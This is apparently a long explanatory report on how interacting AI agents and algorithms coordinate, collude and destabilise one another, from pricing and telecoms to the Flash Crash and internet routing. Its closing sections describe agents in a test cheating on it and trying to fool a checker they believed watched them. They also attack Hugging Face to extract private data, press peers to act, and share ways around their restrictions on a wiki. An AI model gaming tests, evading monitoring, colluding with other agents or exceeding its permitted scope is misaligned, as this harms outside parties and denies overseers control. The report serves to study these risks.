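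Most of these experiments involve two sellers running similar systems, which is the easiest case for collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models sellers that differ in patience and finds that the least patient one has the most to gain by undercutting the others. In the example, a haulier whose system has a *δ* of 0.4 values the high price at £100 and undercutting at £120, so it undercuts even if its rival's *δ* is 0.9. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate the risk of collusion in markets with many sellers and varied software. They apply best to local markets where two or three sellers use the same supplier's software.

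The three firms do not compete with one another, so they cannot collude in this sense. *Institutional AI* cites work on a variant that could apply to them, in which a sales platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. A tendency to take the first offer would be an obvious bias to exploit.

### Could general ability appear in a network first?

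The systems described so far coordinate on something fairly simple, such as a letter, a slot or a price. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind claim that coordination could achieve much more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. The researchers argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that together have the full range of abilities, though no single agent does. They credit earlier work for part of the idea, including Eric Drexler's proposal that very capable AI would come as many limited services instead of one agent.

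The argument starts from the uneven skills of today's models, which solve some very hard problems and fail at some easy ones. This unevenness is well established, but models' abilities change quickly. The paper cites time horizons below three hours for most models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes successfully half the time. In May 2026, METR, which devised the measure, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

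The next claim is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so firms will use many cheaper specialists, and that tools built around a model for one field will make it more specialised still. This forecast is plausible and fits how businesses buy other services, but firms may not bother with specialists if general models become cheap enough.

The specialists must then be able to find each other and hand over work. Protocols for this exist, but few public websites carry the agent cards that A2A relies on. Tomašev and colleagues accept that high costs of connecting agents would keep the network sparse and delay any general ability.

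The central claim is that a network can do what none of its members can do alone. The example is a financial report produced by four agents. One directs the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs code to analyse them. Software of this kind exists, which supports the claim. But because one agent assigns the work, the example shows central direction, and it includes no measurements. Handing work over also adds chances to fail. If the search, extraction, analysis and final summary each independently go right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody checks them, the report is right 66 per cent of the time.

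The last step, from many such combinations to general ability, is an assumption, because nobody has shown that the abilities of separately owned agents add up across the whole range of human tasks. The paper makes its most cautious claim about the case with no one in charge, which it calls "not inconceivable". It also says that a better program for directing the others could cause the change suddenly, though that program would have an owner.

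The hypothesis also requires the network to become general before any single model does, so each advance in single models makes it less likely to come true in that form. Networks could still matter after a single model becomes general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations, but those collectives start from members that are already general.

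A patchwork might form without a clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve but their individual members cannot, and looking for stable, dense clusters in records of which agents exchange work. Both methods require a view of the whole network, which nobody has when the network is emergent. The researchers would rather have agents trade inside designed markets, where such a view is possible.

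### Roles that appear past a critical point

The patchwork argument assumes that agents differ because different firms build them, but identical agents can also become different. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, ten copies of one language model moved around a simulated space and exchanged messages for 100 steps, and they came to behave differently and store different memories. The simulation was small, and agents can differ without dividing up work.

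*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of how useful roles could form. Pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which they gain by doing different things. For example, two lorries arrive at one loading bay, and each lorry's planner can choose Go or Defer. If both go, each loses 1 point, and if both defer, each gains 3. If one goes and the other defers, the first gains 6 and the second 2, an average of 4. Without a signal to tell them apart, the best they can settle on is for each to go half the time, which earns each an average of 2.5.

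The signal comes from their past. Each agent carries a status that rises when it goes, falls when it defers and fades over time. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy reading of the difference between their statuses and goes if its own seems higher. Going then raises its status further. Small chance differences can therefore either fade away or grow into lasting leader and follower roles, depending on the gain of this loop. For a single game of standard strength, the gain is

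*Λ* = (2*β*/*γ*) × *η* × (1 − *ρ*)/*σ*

Here *β* is how strongly actions change an agent's status, *γ* is how fast the status fades, and *σ* is the noise in the reading. The efficiency *η* measures how well an agent draws conclusions from its readings, and *ρ* is the correlation between the statuses of paired agents. Roles form when *Λ* exceeds 1, the same threshold as for the ring of three firms. The difference between agents grows, as it did between the two retailers whose forecasts diverged.

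Suppose *β* equals *γ*, *σ* is 1, pairing is random and each agent takes a single reading, for which *η* is about 0.40. Then *Λ* is 0.8 and no roles form. Halving the noise, pairing high-status agents with low-status ones, or letting each agent average four readings would each double *Λ* to 1.6 on its own.

Roles can appear gradually or all at once, depending on the mix of games. In a simulation with 2,500 agents and three games of different strengths, roles appeared in one game at a time as *β* rose. If many games have the same strength, they all cross the threshold at once.

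Whoever runs the platform where the agents meet controls most of these quantities, by choosing how to pair agents, how clearly to show their standing, how long to keep their records and which tasks to offer. Only *η* depends on the agents themselves. An operator could therefore push a population over the threshold just by improving its matching, and tests of individual agents would not detect the change. The operator may well decide whether roles form, even though no one assigns them, but agents with too low an *η* form none even under the best matching.

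Someone who sampled the platform's records could detect that the threshold was approaching, provided that conditions did not change too quickly. Below the threshold, the spread of statuses is proportional to 1/(1 − *Λ*), so it is twice its minimum at a *Λ* of 0.5 and ten times its minimum at 0.9. Puelma Touzel points out that the operator has no incentive to allow such sampling.

The theory has not been tested against data from real agents. It assumes large populations, tasks in which agents benefit from behaving differently from one another, and agents that present their status truthfully. Puelma Touzel also warns that language models depart from rational play in ways that such theories should not be expected to fit without modification. An emergent network may also have no platform. Among the three firms, each owner sets its own system's memory, and whoever writes the protocol they use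 influences what the systems can learn about one another. People still choose these conditions, but several of them do so separately.

### Coordination or coincidence

Decisions can match without coordination. If every ordering system in a town buys more water before a heatwave, they may all be responding to the weather forecast. Copies of one language model may agree because they share biases. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* reports that two agents in discussion typically moved towards one particular opinion on each topic, mostly within the first round. Looking only at whether their opinions ended up closer together would overstate how much they had persuaded each other.

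Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for coordination by comparing the group with its members. The test measures how well the state of the whole group now predicts the state of the group one step later, then subtracts what each member predicts by itself:

*S* = *I*(*V*(*t*); *V*(*t*+1)) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ(*t*); *V*(*t*+1))

*V* is a measure of the whole group, *X*ₖ is what member *k* does, and *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* indicates that the group carries information that its members do not carry individually. Researchers call this synergy.

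Suppose two retailers' systems each order on either Monday or Thursday, and each one's choices look like coin tosses. But the systems alternate strictly between ordering on the same day one week and on different days the next. Whether they match this week then predicts with certainty whether they will match next week, which is one bit of information. Neither system's day alone predicts anything, so *S* is 1.

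Riedl applied the test to a guessing game in which ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses, and after each round they learn only that the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they have to adjust differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with plain instructions, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

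To rule out chance, Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' histories in time relative to each other, which keeps each agent's pattern but destroys the alignment between them. With all groups pooled, *S* was clearly higher in the real data than in the shuffled data under each set of instructions (*p* below 10⁻¹⁶).

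The test was much weaker for single groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of them had a *p*-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance if the values are well calibrated. The pooled result must therefore come from many groups with mildly low values. A regulator who had the records of only one suspicious network, rather than 600 similar ones, could learn little from this measure.

A positive *S* does not mean that the coordination is useful. Groups with plain instructions showed strong signs of synergy but little alignment with the goal. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only in groups whose agents were instructed to think about the others. Even these groups did not succeed significantly more often. Synergy improved performance only when combined with redundancy (information that several members share), which Riedl interprets as agreement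 on the goal.

The measure can also miss coordination altogether, and can give its lowest score to systems in perfect lockstep, which would worry a competition authority most. Suppose the two retailers' systems both order on Monday one week, both on Thursday the next, and keep alternating. Their shared day this week predicts next week's with certainty, which counts as one bit. Each system's own day predicts it just as well, so one bit is subtracted for each system, and *S* is 1 − 2 = −1.

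The other limits are practical. Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high, so Riedl sorted guesses into two categories and, for a second measure of synergy, looked only at pairs of agents. That measure would miss synergy that exists only among larger sets. All the results come from one task. Riedl and Rosas add in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict or over what interval. An analyst who treats the haulier's planner and pricing module as two parts may get a different answer from one who treats them as a single system.

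Outside the laboratory, the biggest difficulty is ruling out a common cause. Shifting the firms' records in time would break their alignment with the weather as well as with one another, so the effects of a heatwave could be mistaken for coordination. An intervention would be more convincing. The retailer could hold its order at 100 cases for a few weeks and see whether the production run and the delivery offers also become steadier. This would show the retailer's influence on the other two firms, but not their influence on each other, and the retailer would need their records.

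Well-coordinated systems do not necessarily form an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it forms something like beliefs and aims as a group and acts on them. A company can do this, and its views can differ from those of most members. Suppose three directors will buy a lorry only if demand is rising and the price is fair. One accepts both points, one accepts only the first and one only the second. Each point has majority support, but most directors vote against buying, so the board needs a procedure for keeping its views consistent. Tomašev and colleagues expect that AI agents could form groups of this kind, and also looser systems that resemble financial markets. The retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier are a looser system, because nothing in their network forms a view about the £8 they lose together.

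## How interacting optimisers destabilise each other

Interacting systems can destabilise one another. They can oscillate, when each system corrects for the other's last correction and a quantity swings back and forth. They can collide, when systems with no data on one another change the same quantity. Similar systems can also fail together, because they react alike at the same moment.

Real incidents can combine these mechanisms, but each needs a different remedy. Smaller corrections damp an oscillation. In a collision, where systems push the same quantity toward two different targets, smaller corrections only leave it somewhere between them, so somebody has to decide which target to use. A shared failure needs more varied systems or a way to pause them all.

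### Oscillation

Suppose, with invented figures, that the haulier's planner sets next week's delivery charge by how full the lorry was this week, adding 1p a case for each case above the normal load. The retailer's ordering system then cuts its next order by 0.8 cases for each extra penny, which gives a loop gain of −0.8. An order that is 10 cases too high leads to one that is 8 too low, then one that is 6.4 too high, and the swings fade. If the ordering system instead cuts 1.2 cases for each penny, the loop gain is −1.2 and the errors run 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 and keep growing.

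Both systems adjust in the right direction each week. The swings come from the size of their reactions and from the delay, because each system reacts to a situation that the other is about to change.

Mobile phone networks contain automatic functions that can work against each other by tuning the same setting. A phone moves from one cell (the area one antenna serves) to the next when the new signal is better by some margin. A setting called the cell individual offset adjusts that margin for each pair of neighbouring cells. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), the function meant to prevent dropped connections mainly tunes this offset, and operators already run rule-based versions of it on 4G networks. *From 4G to 5G* (2017) explains that load balancing, which moves phones out of crowded cells, can tune the same offset.

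When a cell fills up, the load balancer changes the offset so that phones near the edge leave early. Some of them then have a weak signal and lose their connection or switch straight back. The handover function moves the offset back towards its old value, the cell fills up again, and the load balancer changes the offset again.

*Modeling, implementation and performance analysis of mobility load balancing for LTE downlink* (2016) describes the objectives of load balancing and handover optimisation as potentially conflicting, and says that engineers often look for a compromise. It also presents handover optimisation as a way to make load balancing more stable. The two can therefore help each other when the same operator tunes both.

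### Collision

Conflicts are harder to remove by tuning in newer mobile networks, because an operator can buy control programs, called xApps in the industry's O-RAN standards, from several suppliers and run them side by side. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two xApps request incompatible changes to the same setting. In an indirect conflict, they change different settings to improve the same measure. In an implicit conflict, they change different settings to improve different measures but still interfere with each other.

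Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, put two programs in direct conflict using real radio equipment and three phones. Both programs divided a base station's capacity between a priority group of phones, A, and an ordinary group, B. One gave group A a percentage of the capacity equal to the average of 50% and the percentage of connected phones in that group. The other always split the capacity evenly.

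With one phone in each group, both programs arrived at 50 per cent. Then a second phone joined group A, giving it two of the three phones. The first program's answer rose to (2/3 + 1/2)/2, or 58 per cent, while the second's stayed at 50. Both programs sent their answers to the base station every ten seconds, so the setting kept changing.

In one run, the download speed of the phone in group B swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. Its group's share of capacity moved only between 42 and 50 per cent, so the switching itself may have disturbed the connection. Each program kept sending the same figure rather than correcting for the other, which makes this a collision by mechanism.

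The researchers then added an arbiter to the controller that hosted both programs. It checked every message before the base station received it, and when two messages targeted the same group's share, it rejected the one from the even-split program. The standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second over ten runs without the arbiter and 0.65 over ten runs with it. Every run with the arbiter was steadier than every run without it. The average speed rose only from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, a small change compared with the differences between runs.

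In exchange for this steadiness, the operator gave up the even split whenever the two programs disagreed. The test also used a laboratory network and programs that the researchers wrote to conflict. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, review this field and find that most existing remedies follow fixed rules, which block some actions or undo them after performance has dropped. An arbiter of this kind also needs a point through which every message passes. A single operator's controller provides one, but the retailer, the manufacturer and the haulier have no such point.

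In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon collided, with no mechanism to resolve the conflict between them. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) recounts that only two sellers were offering a biology book called *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in.

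Each day, the two sellers' pricing programs together multiplied the book's price by 0.9963 × 1.270589, or about 1.266. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $20 million in under eight weeks. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before one seller noticed and switched off the automatic pricing. Both rules work against a competitor whose price stays fixed, but neither program had data on the other's rule or an upper limit on price.

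Chiodo and Müller point out that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so testing every pair soon becomes impractical. Pairwise tests would also miss problems that arise only when three systems interact.

*The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (Li, Ren and Lu, 2026) gives an illustrative story closer to the three firms' situation. A platform links several factories and optimises each one separately. The factories become busier, deliveries take longer, and the bottleneck moves from factory to factory. Li and colleagues say the story draws on similar results from two simulation studies and does not record any experiment or company incident.

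Still, the pattern is plausible. In the simplest queueing model, where orders arrive at random and jobs vary randomly in length, the average time an order spends at a factory is the average job length divided by the share of time the factory is idle. If a job takes one day on average, a factory that is busy 80 per cent of the time takes an average of five days to deliver an order, and one that is busy 95 per cent of the time takes twenty. A program that measures only utilisation would record the rise from 80 to 95 per cent as an improvement. But a factory can make this mistake on its own, so a real case would count as a collision only if the factories' decisions had affected one another.

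### Common failure

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the Flash Crash. The main indices were already down more than 4 per cent that day when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report by the SEC, the US securities regulator, and its futures counterpart.

At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first and then began passing them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*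 quotes the official figures for 14 seconds of this trading. The traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This activity contained almost no new demand, but the selling program's rule depended only on volume. At nine per cent of volume, 27,000 contracts traded meant about 2,400 more to sell. Up to this point the crash was mainly a feedback loop between this rule and the traders generating the volume.

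Many trading firms' systems had limits that halted trading if prices moved too fast. Such a limit is prudent for any single firm, because a sudden move may be a data error. But during the US flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the limits took effect at many firms at about the same time. Some firms offered worse prices and others withdrew, leaving some shares with only placeholder bids, as low as a penny, that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2.40 p.m.

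In the futures market, an automatic safeguard stopped the fall. By 28 seconds past 2.45, buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of those at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The company is judging its own safeguard, but the timing supports its view.

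*The Flash Crash*, a later study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records of every trade in these futures on that day and the three days before. High-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern while prices fell, but slower market makers changed theirs. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. A shortage of capacity may therefore explain the fall in futures better than a simultaneous change in behaviour. The common failure is clearer in individual shares, where firms withdrew. Chiodo and Müller also name another contributor, a trader who placed large orders he intended to cancel.

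Systems can fail together even when they are not linked. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' car chargers and appliances. If ten companies each calculate that the grid has room for another 100 megawatts at 2 a.m., and all ten switch on their devices, demand jumps by 1,000 megawatts. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a similar scenario in which trading agents in an electricity market herd and make prices volatile. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

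Shared software makes simultaneous failures far more likely. If ten firms' forecasting systems each go badly wrong on one day in a hundred, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 1 in 100¹⁰, which is effectively zero. If the firms all use the same model and its errors have a single cause, the chance is 1 in 100. Each firm's own records would look the same in both cases, so a firm that checks only its own system cannot tell how exposed it is to a simultaneous failure.

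### May's condition

In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May asked whether a large network of interacting species would settle down after a small disturbance. He assumed that each member would return to normal by itself, and then linked the members at random. For large networks, he found that the whole is almost certainly stable if

*σ* √(*S* × *C*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. Here *S* is the number of members. The connectance *C* is the probability that one given member directly influences another. The strengths of the influences vary randomly around zero, and *σ* is their standard deviation, measured against the rate at which a member recovers when left alone.

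If *C* = 0.2 and *σ* = 0.3, then with 50 members *S* × *C* is 10 and the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the network is stable. With 60 members, *S* × *C* is 12 and the left side is 1.04, so the network is unstable. It becomes unstable at about 56 members.

*S* × *C* is the average number of others that influence each member. In this example it rises from 10 to 12 because each newcomer connects to about a fifth of the network. If the network grew while each member kept about ten influences, the left side would stay at 0.95 at any size. Weaker influences would also allow a larger network, with about four times as many members if *σ* were halved.

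The square root appears because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Business systems may well push each other in the same direction, as when every firm in a supply chain orders more because its customer did. If the ten influences on each member were all +0.3, the total would be 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the network would be unstable long before it reached 50 members. May's condition could therefore make a network of firms look much more stable than it is.

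Other patterns make networks more stable. In 2012, the ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang studied networks in which the two influences in each pair have opposite signs, as between predator and prey. For 60 members and normally distributed strengths, their version of the left side falls from 1.04 to about 0.38. This result assumes that members adjust continuously. When systems act on last week's figures, as with the haulier's charges, opposite influences can produce growing swings.

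Real networks also have hubs and clusters, and firms drop partners that cause trouble, so the networks that exist are partly those that have survived. May's condition concerns small disturbances in very large networks, and a particular network of 50 or 60 members could turn out to be stable or unstable. The condition is more useful as a reason to watch the number and strength of links than as a forecast for any one industry.

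### How internet routing stays stable

The internet has tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no central controller chooses its routes. Each operator announces to its neighbours which blocks of internet addresses it can reach and through which other operators. Each neighbour decides by its own rules whether to accept the announcement, use the route and announce it onwards.

Some combinations of routing rules never settle. Suppose operators A, B and C each have a direct line to D. A would rather go through B, B through C and C through A, but only while that neighbour is using its own direct line. Each operator therefore uses its direct line exactly when its preferred neighbour does not. If A goes direct, B does not, so C does, so A must not. If A does not go direct, B does, so C does not, so A must. The three keep changing routes for ever, although each preference is reasonable.

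In 2001, the computer scientists Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford published conditions that rule this out. They start from the commercial relations between operators. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry traffic for each other's customers free of charge. The conditions are:

- An operator prefers routes that it learned from its customers to routes from peers or providers.
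- It announces routes from its customers to everybody, but announces routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
- No operator is indirectly its own provider, so the chain of payments never forms a circle.

Routes then settle in a definite order. Routes through customers settle first, from the bottom of the chain of payments up, because each depends only on operators further down. An operator without such a route uses a peer or a provider. Peers announce only customer routes, which have already settled, and routes from providers settle from the top down. The network settles regardless of the order in which messages arrive, and it settles again after a line fails.

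When D is a customer of all three operators in the triangle, A may prefer B's route to its own direct line only if B is also A's customer. The endless switching would require B to be A's customer, C to be B's and A to be C's, a circle that the last condition forbids.

Most operators also have a financial reason to follow the first two conditions, because they earn money on customers' traffic and usually pay for traffic through providers. However, the guarantee covers stability but not speed, and some operators have arrangements that do not fit the categories. Routing is also only partly emergent, because engineers designed the shared protocol, although nobody planned the pattern of links.

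The three firms could borrow the idea of limiting what a system passes on. The retailer's system could mark the 20 extra cases as bought for a discount, and the manufacturer's scheduler could leave marked cases out of its forecasts, which would break the loop. But the retailer would have to gain something from marking its orders honestly, as operators gain from their own rule.

### Route leaks and signed authorisation

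A route leak occurs when an operator passes on a route beyond its intended neighbours, for example by announcing one provider's routes to another provider. The second provider prefers routes from its customers, which helps keep routing stable, but this preference means it may accept the leaked route over better ones and spread it further.

A large route leak in June 2019 began with an optimisation system. DQE, a network operator in Pennsylvania, used software that split blocks of addresses into smaller ones to steer its own traffic. One of its customers, a small metals company, passed the routes for these smaller blocks to its other provider, Verizon, which accepted them and announced them to the rest of the internet. Routers choose the route for the smallest matching block, so they sent traffic for many large services towards the metals company's connection. Cloudflare reported losing about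 15 per cent of its global traffic at the worst point. Routing settled on routes that could not carry the load and stayed there until the companies involved withdrew them.

In other incidents, an operator announces addresses that belong to another network. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its provider passed the announcement on to other networks, and YouTube was unreachable for much of the world for about two hours.

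Signed origin authorisation now limits this. The holder of a block of addresses signs a statement that names the operator allowed to announce it and the smallest piece into which that operator may split it. The five regional registries that allocate addresses vouch for the signatures. An operator that checks these statements can reject an announcement that comes from the wrong origin or covers too small a piece. By mid-2024, holders had signed statements for more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older address system and the one with more routes.

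This check would have caught Pakistan Telecom's announcement. It would also have caught the pieces of Cloudflare's addresses in 2019, because Cloudflare had signed a limit on how small the announced blocks could be, but Verizon was not running it. It does not catch a leak that keeps the original origin and block size, because the signature covers who may start an announcement, not who may pass it on. A newer scheme, still at an early stage, has each operator sign a list of its providers so that others can recognise a path that no customer should have passed on.

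Origin authorisation lets each operator decide which routes to accept, but registries still hold some central authority. A registry that withdrew a certificate by mistake could remove the protection from a valid route. The damage would be limited because operators that check routes normally treat a route with no signed statement as unknown and still accept it. For the same reason, the checks don't protect holders who have signed nothing.

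## Networks that AI agents have formed in practice

Internet operators choose their neighbours and agree terms with them, but in 2026 groups of AI agents made contact without any such terms. Three cases left enough of a record to study. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing built a message board and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In May and June, agents that apparently also came from OpenAI pooled test answers on a German wiki. From January, agents with thousands of different owners posted on Moltbook, a site built for agents.

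### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone, through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running under reduced safeguards. The company let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the evidence on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board.

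The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be solved through the specified weakness. Agents with such a target searched widely for another way to pass. They all fetched software from the same internal store, where some came across traces of other agents at work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, found that it could leave text in the store, and on the evening of 8 July it left a request for ideas. Other agents found the request and posted messages beside it. The agents thus first made contact through marks in a shared record, a process called stigmergy, and soon began to converse.

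Three hours after the request, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had sent 1,953, so new agents were joining more slowly. More joined when OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators could sort roughly 70,000 messages by type. Of these, 53 per cent shared information or ideas, and most of the ideas were ways to cheat on the test. Another 27 per cent were questions or requests, and 10 per cent were reports of results. The rest coordinated work or came from automatic logging.

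Ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 met an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and gave that agent its notes. This successor then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the board's total while it was active. Recipients often split their work and handed parts to others, much as contractors became managers in Smith's contract net. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the successor.

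The successor was influential but did not control the group. It could not stop any other agent, and other agents were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Conventions also spread without a designer. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent introduced the same idea, apparently without seeing the first attempt. Roughly eight hours after that, a third agent examined such a mailbox and copied it. By 13 July, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes.

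Agents also asked one another to hold off on an action, or announced a plan and invited objections. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. In a different case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier step, received no objections and went ahead.

### How the attack spread

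The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the test. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract private data, and another reproduced it and posted the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other work to join in. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent, when 533 were active. About 700 took part in all.

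In terms of the branching number, contact was rare but acceptance was high. At most 6 per cent of the agents ever used the board, if OpenAI launched at least 20,000, but nearly all of those active on it on 11 July joined the attack. Every reader of a board can also see each post, so one suggestion could lead to hundreds of acceptances without being passed from one agent to the next.

Most agents seem to have had their own reason to join. An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Of these agents, 97 were looking for information about the scoring, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wrote about helping their peers. The investigators did not check the labels closely. The transcripts also show agents deferring to their peers. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then continued, "task impossible,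 peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections rarely changed what an agent did.

Some agents accepted suggestions that could only harm their own results. The group wanted to run experiments that might ruin the target of any agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. One agent agreed, then tried to postpone, and apparently went ahead after another pressed it to keep its promise. An ordering system that compares its own costs would have refused. But one OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which may partly explain this behaviour.

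The group's largest projects rested on a shared mistake about how answers would be checked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without attacking their targets. But they had concluded from the paper that introduced the test that a checker would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI used no such checker, and according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

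The agents corrected other errors much faster. When some agents' working environments reset without warning, agents first blamed a shortage of memory, but they dropped that explanation as others reported resets without a shortage. They probably corrected this error faster because evidence about resets kept arriving. By contrast, an agent could not report its score to the others because it stopped running once it submitted an answer. A false belief also lasted in the lock-in simulation because no outside result came back.

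Some of this account is uncertain because the investigators could not read millions of words themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The counts of messages and participants are more certain than the accounts of motive. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and agreed the seven questions with the investigators, including one that OpenAI had requested. The investigators took no payment.

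### What ended the attack, and what came back

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process killed them, because no agent had written about a budget running out at that time. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The group did not break up through internal conflict.

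Removing a board did not stop agents from communicating. In June, agents were exchanging messages through the store. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. The first transcripts from the new test start at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day agents were leaving messages for one another again. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the main board and adopted its practice of signing messages to prove who had sent them.

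These returns are weaker evidence of self-reinforcement than they may seem. The early board reappeared after a wipe because OpenAI ran the same kind of test on similar agents with the same shared store. The main board grew partly because useful posts attracted and kept contributors, and partly because OpenAI kept supplying new agents. Nobody has separated the two effects, so the loop gain is unknown.

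The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, though this is the company's judgement of its own safeguards.

### The German wiki

In September 2026, independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that agents had been posting on DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) quotes their account of about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a task that required looking things up on the web, and were supposed to read websites without writing to them. They asked one another for answers, pooled results and shared ways to get around their restrictions.

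According to Willison's timeline, agents made test edits on a different wiki on 11 May and began posting links on DSEWiki on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. If the total was 18,000, nearly three quarters came in that week.

The published totals differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, while Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. Neither total shows how many agents took part, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Each name posted about five messages on average, far fewer than the nearly 60 messages and files per agent on the Hugging Face board.

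It is unclear how the agents came to use the same wiki. One possible explanation is that copies of one model, given the same problem, try the same websites in a similar order. They could then reach the same wiki without communicating, just as ordering systems all buy more water before a heatwave. Once there, they could read and answer one another's posts, and could have formed a network that way.

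It is hard to tell how far the agents acted on what they read, because the researchers had the posts but not the transcripts. They could see an agent post an answer but not whether another agent submitted it. The requests and replies make it very likely that the agents accepted some of each other's posts. But nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from the posts alone, whereas Wijk and colleagues could calculate one for the attack.

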